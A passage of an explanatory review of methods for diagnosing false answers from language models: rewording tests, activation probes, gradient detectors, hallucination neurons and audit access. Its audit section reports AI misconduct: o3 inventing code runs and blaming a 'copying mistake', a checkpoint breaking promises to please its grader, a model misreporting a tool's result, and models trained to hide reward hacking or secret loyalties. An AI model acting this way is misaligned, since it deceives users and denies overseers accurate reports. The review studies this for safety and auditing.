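Other behavioural tests suggest that many facts are hard for a model to retrieve rather than absent. Kim and colleagues classed an error as recoverable if any rewording corrected it, and found that most errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were recoverable. Their labels stabilised after about ten paraphrases. One or two would not have been enough, because in a typical recoverable case only 13% of the paraphrases produced the right answer with Llama and 17% with Gemma. At 13%, if attempts were independent,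 ten paraphrases would all fail about a quarter of the time.

When a single correct answer counts as success, a model can succeed by a lucky guess. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings give 150 attempts, and a model that picked birthdays at random would get the right one at least once in about a third of such trials. The typical success rates are far too high to be explained this way, but lucky guesses are still a concern for questions with few plausible answers. The paraphrases do not seem to have given the answers away, since on average they did not make the correct answer more likely for either recoverable or persistent errors.

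Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models, and found no significant effect of phrasing. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and Kim and colleagues' can both be true. Calderon and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores, which stay the same if rewording makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. Kim and colleagues began with wrong answers, so they could detect only the corrections.

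Reversing a question did reduce recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four answers to choose from, most of the 13 models did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. The models had evidently stored the connection and could recognise it, but could not always produce it. An engineer could make the same comparison for Sarteno, but "Which composer was born in Genoa?" would not work because it has many right answers. Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact whose questions had more than one right answer.

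Letting a model reason first was perhaps the most informative change tested. In models built for reasoning, it corrected 40–65% of failures on encoded facts but only 5–20% on facts the model had not encoded. This separates the two kinds of failure at least as clearly as steering did, and it requires no access to activations. The models also became more consistent when they reasoned, which suggests that reasoning doesn't work just by producing more varied answers, one of which happens to be right. The models could still have inferred some answers from other facts instead of recalling them.

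The popularity of the subject should affect how one interprets a failure. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. If a strong model gets the birthplace of an obscure composer with a Wikipedia page wrong, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have failed to learn it. The same inference would be unsafe for a small model such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had failed to encode about 85% of the facts.

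Text supplied with a question is easier to test as a cause because an engineer can remove it. For each question, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sampled 15 answers with no supporting passage, with a correct one, and with one that another model had rewritten to contain plausible falsehoods. They tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. On some questions, a model was right more than 60% of the time without a passage and less than 40% of the time with the misleading one. For these questions, the comparison shows that the misleading passage caused the drop in accuracy and that the model could answer without help.

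The uncertainty score stayed low when the answers changed from right to wrong, so it would not have flagged the errors. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election raised the top token's raw score from 30.6 to 45.3. Semantic Energy counts high raw scores as a sign of reliability, so it would presumably have rated the false answer as more reliable than the correct one.

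Other questions in the same prompt can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models on 3,000 questions, asked once separately and once in groups of five. Nearly all the models did better when the questions were separate. Within the groups, accuracy fell from 51% on the first question to 30% on the fifth. If a model gives someone's birthplace as Turin in a long biographical answer but as Genoa when asked only about the birthplace, the error is probably not due to missing knowledge.

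### From a class of cause to a component

Varying the question can therefore distinguish some broad classes of cause: the model can't produce the fact under any tested condition, it can produce the fact under other conditions, or it took the falsehood from the prompt. Resampling the original question can't distinguish them when the answers look alike. None of these tests required reading the model's activations, but identifying the component at fault is harder.

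A change in a model's behaviour tends to go with a change in its internal computation. ul Islam and colleagues examined 240 pairs of short and long answers from four Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters. They switched off each attention head and MLP block in turn to find the smallest set of these components that largely accounted for each answer, then measured the overlap between the short and long answers' sets (shared components divided by all components in either set). The overlap averaged 0.316 when both answers were right and 0.272 when only one was. A classifier using six such similarity measures distinguished the two kinds of pair with 76–78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

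This predicts behaviour from internals, but a detector would need to do the reverse. Even if an engineer could reverse the method, it would estimate only how similar two computations were, and a low similarity does not identify the part that failed. Some of the difference may also arise simply because one answer in a mismatched pair is wrong.

In a preliminary test in *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues steered different parts of Llama at the same nominal strength on Natural Questions. Steering MLP blocks corrected 32% of the errors on known questions, compared with 15% for whole attention layers and 13% for selected attention heads. Each intervention corrected about 2% of the errors on unknown questions. All three distinguished errors on known questions from errors on unknown ones, so here too, the success of any one is no reason to locate the fault in the component it steered. The researchers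 chose the heads because steering them did the least damage to correct answers.

The known and unknown classes also do not correspond exactly to the two faults that Yu and colleagues found. Recall of a known fact could fail at extraction, or at enrichment if an unusual introduction disturbed how the model processed the name. A model that had stored both the right birthplace and a false one would pass the knowledge test, and so would a model in which an association with Turin had overridden the truth.

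More carefully chosen prompts might narrow the search to a stage of the computation. Most language models process text from left to right, so the vectors at Sarteno's name depend only on the text up to that point. Suppose "Livia Sarteno was born in the city of" produces "Turin" and "Livia Sarteno's native city is" produces "Genoa". If the model splits the name into the same tokens in both prompts, the enrichment at the name is identical, and the difference must arise at later positions. The introductions in *HACK* come before the question and can affect every step, so they do not allow this inference. A matched pair would give the engineer reason to suspect the later steps, but it would not show which of the many attention heads or MLP blocks at those positions led the model to answer "Turin".

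## Detectors that read internal activations

An engineer who has the model's weights can look inside the model for the component at fault. They might start with a probe, but a probe that flags "Turin" could be detecting the fault itself, or only something that tends to accompany false answers, such as an obscure subject.

### What a probe adds to the output

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested probes on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. They count any error as a hallucination, including faulty reasoning. They found that a probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. Many earlier probes read the last token of a response, but in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token to read is "Hartford". On trivia questions, reading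 the answer instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for the chat version of Mistral 7B.

The probe beat the other scores in the main comparison, though not always by much. On trivia, with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the probe reached 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the lowest raw score among the answer's tokens, which requires no training, and 0.73 for P(True).

The probes also depended heavily on their training data. Orgad and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most results were better than chance, but the measure was generous because it counted a signal that pointed the wrong way as a success. Overall, the probes did little better on new datasets than the model's final scores alone. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. If all false answers shared one internal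 fault, a probe trained on one task should have done better on the rest.

Orgad and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives more direct evidence about causes. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select the one most likely to be right. For some groups of questions on which the model did not tend to give the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. If a probe scored an occasional "Genoa" above the usual "Turin", that would suggest that the model had encoded Livia Sarteno's real birthplace, which would make missing knowledge a less likely cause. The method needs at least one right answer among the samples, so it can't help when all of them are "Turin".

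### Predicting behaviour from activations

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make. They sorted trivia questions by the pattern of the model's 30 sampled answers to each, then predicted that pattern from the activations of a single greedy answer. The AUROC was 0.84–0.90 for identifying questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59–0.67 for identifying those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

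These categories describe behaviour, so even a perfect probe would only predict what the engineer could learn by sampling. It would save time, but it wouldn't explain why the model repeats "Turin". The probes also performed poorly on repeated errors, and sampling can show that an answer is repeated but not that it is false.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, an output-based score, from a model's activations. For each question, they saved the activations of one greedy answer, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. The probes learned to distinguish high entropy from low with an AUROC of roughly 0.7–0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and worked almost as well on activations from before the model began to answer.

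To check that the probe was tracking uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

On datasets not used in training, these probes detected false answers better than probes trained on correctness did, with an average AUROC 0.02–0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. Sampling was still more accurate, but it took about ten times as much computation.

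Access to activations doesn't by itself provide new information about the cause of a falsehood. A semantic entropy probe reads activations, but it is trained to predict the entropy of the sampled answers, so even a perfect probe would miss a false answer, such as "Turin", that the model gives in every sample.

### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues tested whether probes detect falsehoods from some causes better than others, using questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. As an illustration, a model's association between Barack Obama and Chicago can make it give the wrong birthplace, but can also help it answer correctly that he taught law there. (The paper's own example of a correct answer is that he *studied* in Chicago, which is a mistake.) If the same process produces both answers, a probe may be unable to tell them apart.

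The researchers put 12,293 such questions to Llama 3 8B, which answered 3,506 correctly. Using their attention-blocking test, they classed 1,406 of the errors as "associated", meaning driven by an association with the person's name, and the other 7,381 as "unassociated". By this measure, about 16% of the errors depended on the name as strongly as a typical correct answer does.

They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately, with correct answers for comparison. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

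| Detector | What it reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | Activations | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the person's name | Activations | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | Attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Sampling consistency | Text of five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | Output probabilities | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

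Sampling consistency and token probability are the output-based detectors, while the popularity score uses neither the output nor the activations. Every method did well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones, and the results for Mistral 7B were similar. Access to activations helped, but the best probe scored only 0.07 higher than sampling consistency on associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the answer is true. Their measurements suggest that when little information about the person reaches the last position, the vector there mostly reflects the wording of the question. Many questions share that wording, so the vectors for unassociated errors resemble one another and a probe can easily find them. For correct answers and associated errors, information about each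 person makes the vectors differ, and the two groups overlap almost completely. The result fits the surname experiments, where a linear probe and the confidence scores both failed as the planted link grew stronger.

Associated errors and correct answers look similar partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name at least as much as the average correct answer did, so the two groups were bound to look alike when they later blocked attention layer by layer. They acknowledge this, and offer as independent evidence that the groups also responded alike to corrupted vectors at the person's name and at the last position. The test at the name isn't fully independent. Only attention moves information between positions, so corrupting those vectors can affect the answer only through the same route that they had blocked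 to sort the errors. The detector results are stronger evidence, since none of the detectors used the blocked runs.

The table also suggests that outputs carry information about this type of cause. Associated errors had about the same token probabilities as correct answers, while unassociated errors had much lower ones. Once a reference work has shown that an answer is false, the answer's probability should therefore help separate the two kinds of error, perhaps with an AUROC near 0.86, though Cheang and colleagues did not test this. The sorting may also exaggerate the difference in probability, because blocking attention can shift more probability when the answer is confident.

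The popularity of the person in a question provides similar evidence without access to the model. The model made associated errors on 14% of questions about the most popular people and unassociated errors on 34%, so about 29% of its errors were associated. For the least popular people, about 1% of its errors were associated.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The overlap between associated errors and correct answers also limits refusal training, a common repair. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. The second rate was no higher than the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly.

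Training on associated errors instead produced a refusal rate of only 33% even for that group. If "Turin" came from Sarteno's association with the city, teaching the model to say "I don't know" would probably also make it refuse many questions it would otherwise answer correctly. With a correct diagnosis, the engineer could avoid trying this.

### Gradient sensitivity

Another kind of detector disturbs the model and measures how it responds. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) presents one designed for repeated errors. It uses the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's loss changes as each weight changes. This loss is low when the model gives its own answer a high probability, so the method doesn't require the correct answer.

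The detector finds the name or other key term in the answer and computes the gradient for the weights in the last layer. It then adds random noise to the vectors that represent the question and computes the gradient again. The suspicion score is

S = |g| × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where g is the original gradient, |g| is its length, g′ is the gradient after the noise, and the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. If |g| is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, S is 0.2. If the noise turns the gradient further, so that the cosine is 0.3, S is 1.4.

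To test the method on repeated errors, the researchers sampled five answers per question and kept only questions whose answers largely agreed. The method had the highest AUROC in every case, at 0.70–0.78 across two Llama models and three datasets. Its lead over the next best method ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.12. The test evidently still contained some disagreement, because discrete semantic entropy reached 0.76 in one case and would score exactly 0.5 if every set of answers agreed completely.

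The size of the advantage also depends on how the researchers mark the answers. On the full datasets, the gradient method came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when they marked answers by similarity of meaning, and in six when they marked them by overlap in wording.

### Whether sharpness means memorisation

Liew and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. They propose that facts a model has learned from many contexts lie in wide, flat valleys, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Repeated errors would lie in narrow, steep valleys, because the model has memorised them from a few unreliable examples. Noise should then disturb the gradient much more for an error than for a fact.

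They measured part of this directly, though in a small sample from a single model. For 50 correct answers and 50 repeated errors by Llama 3 8B, they estimated the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. The curvature was 2.5 times as large for the errors on average, and it correlated strongly with the detector's score (0.855).

The claim about memorisation is an inference, because Liew and colleagues did not trace any of the errors to training examples or plant falsehoods to see whether they produced steep valleys. They also concede that a model may have memorised rare true facts in the same way, and the detector would then flag those too. A high score for "Turin" could mean that the model had memorised a falsehood, but "Genoa" might have scored just as high if the model had learned it from a single web page.

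Differences in confidence are another possible explanation. In the simplest case, a choice between two answers, the curvature of the loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the model's answer. The curvature would be about 2.5 times as large at a probability of 86% as at 95%. The researchers required both groups to have probabilities above 80%, so a difference of that size is possible. The length of the gradient also shrinks as p approaches 1, so the detector's score partly measures confidence.

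The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. A common misconception should appear in many training contexts, so under that explanation it should lie in a flat valley and escape detection. But the method scored 0.66–0.70 on these questions.

The mathematical argument linking the score to curvature assumes small noise, but the default noise was 14 times as large as the question's own vectors for Llama 3 8B and 47 times for Mistral 7B. With noise a hundredth of that size, detection on trivia was about as good for Llama 3 8B, so the method doesn't depend on the large setting. Replacing the noise with irrelevant text in the prompt, such as "I just drank a coffee", worked nearly as well on trivia. The score seems to respond to many kinds of disturbance, which is useful for detection but makes the score harder to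 attribute to one cause.

### Neurons that predict hallucinations

If a few components were responsible for false answers, an engineer might be able to monitor them or switch them off. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such components among the neurons, the individual units of a model's MLP blocks. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. The wrong answers to a question did not have to match, so this selection does not isolate cases where the model repeats the same wrong answer.

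The H-Neurons paper measured how much each neuron contributed to its block's output for every answer. It then trained a classifier on these measurements, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero, and used the name "H-Neurons" for the neurons that raised the predicted chance of a hallucination. These made up less than 0.1% of neurons in each of six models. Classifiers based on them were right about 70–84% of the time on new trivia answers, compared with 56–68% for classifiers based on the same number of random neurons.

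The classifiers often worked on other subjects too, but not in every model. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy reached 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but was only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, worse than the 50.6% from classifiers using random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted a false premise, adopted misleading text from the prompt, gave up a right answer when the user expressed doubt, or followed a harmful instruction. The pattern was not entirely regular, and in the smallest model the tendency to give way to the user rose and then fell as the factor increased.

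Changing the neurons changed behaviour, so this evidence goes beyond prediction. But the behaviour was compliance, and the tests did not establish that these neurons produced the false trivia answers. Gao and colleagues think the same tendency to satisfy the user makes a model guess instead of admitting ignorance. If so, the neurons would resemble the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and would help explain why a model answers at all rather than why it says "Turin" in particular.

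### A second look at the neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, and the main finding held up. Using only two to nine of 348,160 neurons, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.74–0.81 on trivia and 0.61–0.63 on Google searches. They reached 0.96–0.97 on biomedical questions, but those figures may overstate the method's performance. Kossen and colleagues noticed that the same collection contains many yes-or-no questions, and that a probe could predict semantic entropy well just by detecting them.

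Switching off the "hallucination neurons" made both models slightly less accurate, whereas a repair would have raised their accuracy. Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia, and the medical model's fell from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. Both drops were statistically significant. Switching off random neurons from the same layers left Gemma's accuracy at 48.2%, so more than half of its drop may have had nothing to do with the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the intervention harmed the models' general abilities, and they call this missing check the most important gap to fill.

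They also tested whether the selected neurons were special. Of 22 neurons that the classifiers selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier that keeps as few as possible needs only one of them, and small details of the sample can decide which. Two signs suggest that this happened:

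- Repeating the selection on resampled data gave different neurons. On average, two selections shared 45–69% of all the neurons that appeared in either, depending on the dataset.
- With a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

No neuron was selected for all three datasets, yet a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.87 on the biomedical questions. The selected neurons therefore seem to carry part of a signal that is spread over many more. An engineer could use a few of them as a detector, but would have no good reason to identify those particular neurons as the source of an error.

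### When several explanations pass the tests

Better methods might find a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the standard tests of a mechanistic explanation leave only one candidate. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. The networks were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation.

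The tests never singled out one explanation. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Starting from a proposed algorithm didn't settle on one explanation either, because interventions supported several algorithms for the same network and supported the same algorithm at several places in it.

The function "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, illustrates the problem. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is true and ruling out the case where both are. Alternatively, it could check for the first input without the second, then for the second without the first. Both methods always give the same answers, and a network's internal units may fit both descriptions well enough to pass the tests.

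This problem differs from the limit on what sampled answers can reveal. Someone who sees only answers lacks information about the computation. Méloux and colleagues had every weight and activation, but a person's simplified explanation of the computation was still ambiguous. Their networks were tiny, so the result doesn't prove that every explanation of a language model has alternatives. But large models have more components and a good deal of redundancy, and Wang and Veitch's successful edits at random attention heads suggest that they have the same problem.

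An engineer doesn't always need a unique explanation. If changing either of two components turns "Turin" into "Genoa" without side effects, both meet the definition of an internal cause, and either can be used for the repair. Uniqueness matters more when someone claims that the fault lies in only one place. It also matters when they expect a repair to work on other errors, since two explanations that fit the same tests may predict different results on new prompts.

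### From prediction to a unique explanation

Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about an internal cause, listed from easiest to hardest to obtain: successful prediction, an intervention that changes the output, and evidence that rules out other explanations. The table classifies each study by the strongest kind it provides.

| Study | What the internal signal predicts | What an intervention changed | Is the explanation unique? |
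|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues | Semantic entropy and false answers | No internal intervention | Not tested |
| Orgad and colleagues | False answers and patterns of error | No internal intervention | Not tested |
| Liew and colleagues | False answers, including repeated ones | Gradients, but only to compute the score | Not tested |
| Cheang and colleagues | Mostly unassociated errors | Output probabilities | Not tested |
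| Gao and colleagues | False answers | Compliance with the user | Not tested |
| Cavus and colleagues | False answers | Accuracy, by 2.4 points or less | No, most neurons have close substitutes |
| Méloux and colleagues | Not a detector | Outputs of small networks | No, several explanations pass |

Liew and colleagues add noise, but this does not test their explanation, because they never changed the sharpness of an answer to see whether its truth also changed. The work on known and unknown names went further for individual errors, since suppressing the "known answer" features removed the false answer about Andrej Karpathy.

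Cheang and colleagues come closest to sorting errors by cause, because they define their categories by what happens when they block part of the computation. But their intervention measures how much an answer depends on the subject's name, and true answers depend on it too. Blocking attention to Sarteno's name might well remove the false answer "Turin", but it would remove the correct answer "Genoa" for the same reason in a model that knew her birthplace.

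## What an audit can conclude from each kind of evidence

An auditor investigates a model and reports on it to someone else. Auditors often have far less access than the researchers who blocked attention or switched off neurons, and many can only send prompts and read the replies. The research laboratory Transluce worked this way in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025.

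### Actions that o3 invented

Transluce tested o3, a reasoning model, without a tool for running code, but the model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it described doing a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copying over the numbers. In another, it presented a large number as prime and claimed to have tested it. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake.

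Transluce could tell from the outputs that these claims were false, because it knew which tools the model had and because a language model has no laptop. The outputs also showed that the behaviour recurred across many conversations and occurred in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models.

They did not establish the cause. Transluce proposed several, and presented them as hypotheses:

- Training that rewards only correct answers may teach a model to bluff, since admitting that it can't do a task earns nothing.
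- A model that had a code tool during training may go on describing its use when the tool is gone.
- The system discards the model's hidden reasoning after each turn. A user who asks how the model got an earlier answer is asking about something it can no longer see, so it may make up an account.

These hypotheses predict different things. If discarded reasoning were the whole cause, the model should not invent actions in its first reply, and its later accounts should become accurate once it could see its old reasoning. If the missing tool were the cause, restoring it should help, and telling the model plainly that it has no such tool might help too. An outside auditor can try the tool test, but OpenAI controls what happens to the hidden reasoning. The hypothesis about rewards is harder to test because it requires versions of the model from different points in training.

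*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, used checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on a different set of generated documents. One set stated that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

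The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so late in training the model's honesty depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues needed this intervention because of the same identification problem that affects sampled answers. A model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimises for what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise the statement as a test.

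The result makes Transluce's hypothesis about rewards more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the study didn't test whether the model invents tool use, and the checkpoints differ from the publicly released o3.

The diagnosis of another o3 behaviour, based only on prompt changes, is less settled. *Why did my model do that?* varied the instructions to find out why o3 and the Chinese model R1 underperformed in a test environment. It concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of the underperformance, with little or no evidence of self-preservation. A reply disagreed strongly about o3, citing earlier work with a more detailed set of prompt changes, including tests of whether the model was sensitive to consequences. The dispute was over whether enough prompt changes had been tested to rule out self-preservation, not whether the prompts changed the behaviour.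 Any auditor who can only vary prompts will have the same problem.

### Causes that developers checked

Anthropic found a related case when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy, which misled the user about what the tool had returned.

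*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with two models built from the one under study. The first turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The reconstructions capture 60–80% of the variation in the activations. After training, the researchers read the texts the first model produced.

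For the arithmetic problem, the texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later referred back to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the misreported number, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outcompeted a feature for 92 on the tool's output.

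Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than one method alone, but in this case both methods only read the model's activations without changing them. An auditor without access to the activations could still test the explanation by giving the model sums that are too hard to do without the tool. If the model relies on an answer it has already computed, it should report the tool's result faithfully on those sums.

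Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's texts often contain false details about the prompt, although the general theme tends to be right and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. If an auditor quotes a single striking sentence from one of these texts, that sentence may be a hallucination by the tool's own model.

In a second case, the developer's own records provided the better evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any plausible cue, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found training data that matched.

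*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors without reading activations. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as everything else. This pointed to the setting but didn't show what had gone wrong in training. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the training data.

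This was a stylistic habit, not a falsehood, but a reward could presumably favour a false claim in the same way. Someone outside OpenAI might have found the link with the Nerdy setting by sampling the model's outputs, but the reward scores were only in the company's records.

### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knew the cause beforehand in any of these cases, so it is hard to say how often such methods get it wrong. Researchers can measure the error rate by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. According to the invented paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate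 and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find the objective.

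The fourth team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two, though people often cite this result in favour of access to internals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data.

A later test on the same planted objective partly supports each side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit the model with different tools. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the agent found the root cause in 12% of runs with their activation-reading tool but no training data, and almost never with conversation or sparse autoencoders alone. So the activations contained the information. But when the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the activation-reading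 tool added nothing.

A single planted objective may also favour one method by accident. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including inventing citations about AI safety, flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The models learned these either from example conversations or from documents describing the behaviour, and then learned not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, a more lenient standard than most readers of an audit report would apply.

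With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text without the chat format (58.0%)
- writing what the user might say next (53.2%)
- completing a reply whose opening words the investigator had supplied (51.6%)

None of these reads activations, though many chat products don't offer such control over the format.

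The tools that read or changed activations did worse than these three. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads.

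The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often had the relevant evidence but failed to interpret it. A more capable model might extract more information from activations. Black-box methods also have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Most of their own tasks also involve identifying what a model tends to do, and an auditor can identify a habit of inventing citations without knowing which computation produces it.

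*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing causal explanations. Its system looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary transcripts and edits the prompt to find what causes it, sampling 30 responses each time. In one case a model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

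The researchers then gave another model the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Versions of this model that could also use one of three tools for reading activations predicted no better than the version that only read the transcript. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them.

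Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviours were mostly simple, and that developers tend to use these tools for more sophisticated ones. They still advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive. Given this result, auditors can take the easy precaution of having someone explain the behaviour from the transcript alone before anyone looks at the activations. If the explanation from the activations matches, it corroborates the first one but adds little.

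### How much access auditors should have

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for wider access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that queries cover too few of the possible inputs, can produce misleading explanations and offer little guidance on how to fix a fault. Auditors with access to the weights can use gradients to search for failures more efficiently and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities or knowledge it doesn't normally show. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's test results.

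The results from *AuditBench* and from Karvonen and colleagues support the objection that reading activations is too immature to justify the trouble, but they don't count against the rest of the proposal. Højmark and colleagues learned about o3 by training its checkpoints further, and OpenAI used reward scores to trace its models' references to goblins. On present evidence, an auditor who could ask for only one thing beyond prompts would probably do better with training records than with activations.

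Security is a more serious objection, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work without holding a copy, either by running their methods remotely on the developer's computers or by working at a secure site, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. These arrangements take staff and money, and some methods are themselves expensive. For example, the activation-reading tool in the Opus audit required training two additional large models.

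Auditors can read a model's written reasoning more easily than they can inspect its internals, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A duty to undergo an audit does not by itself give the auditor a right to inspect activations or training records, and auditors' conclusions about the causes of falsehoods will depend on that access.

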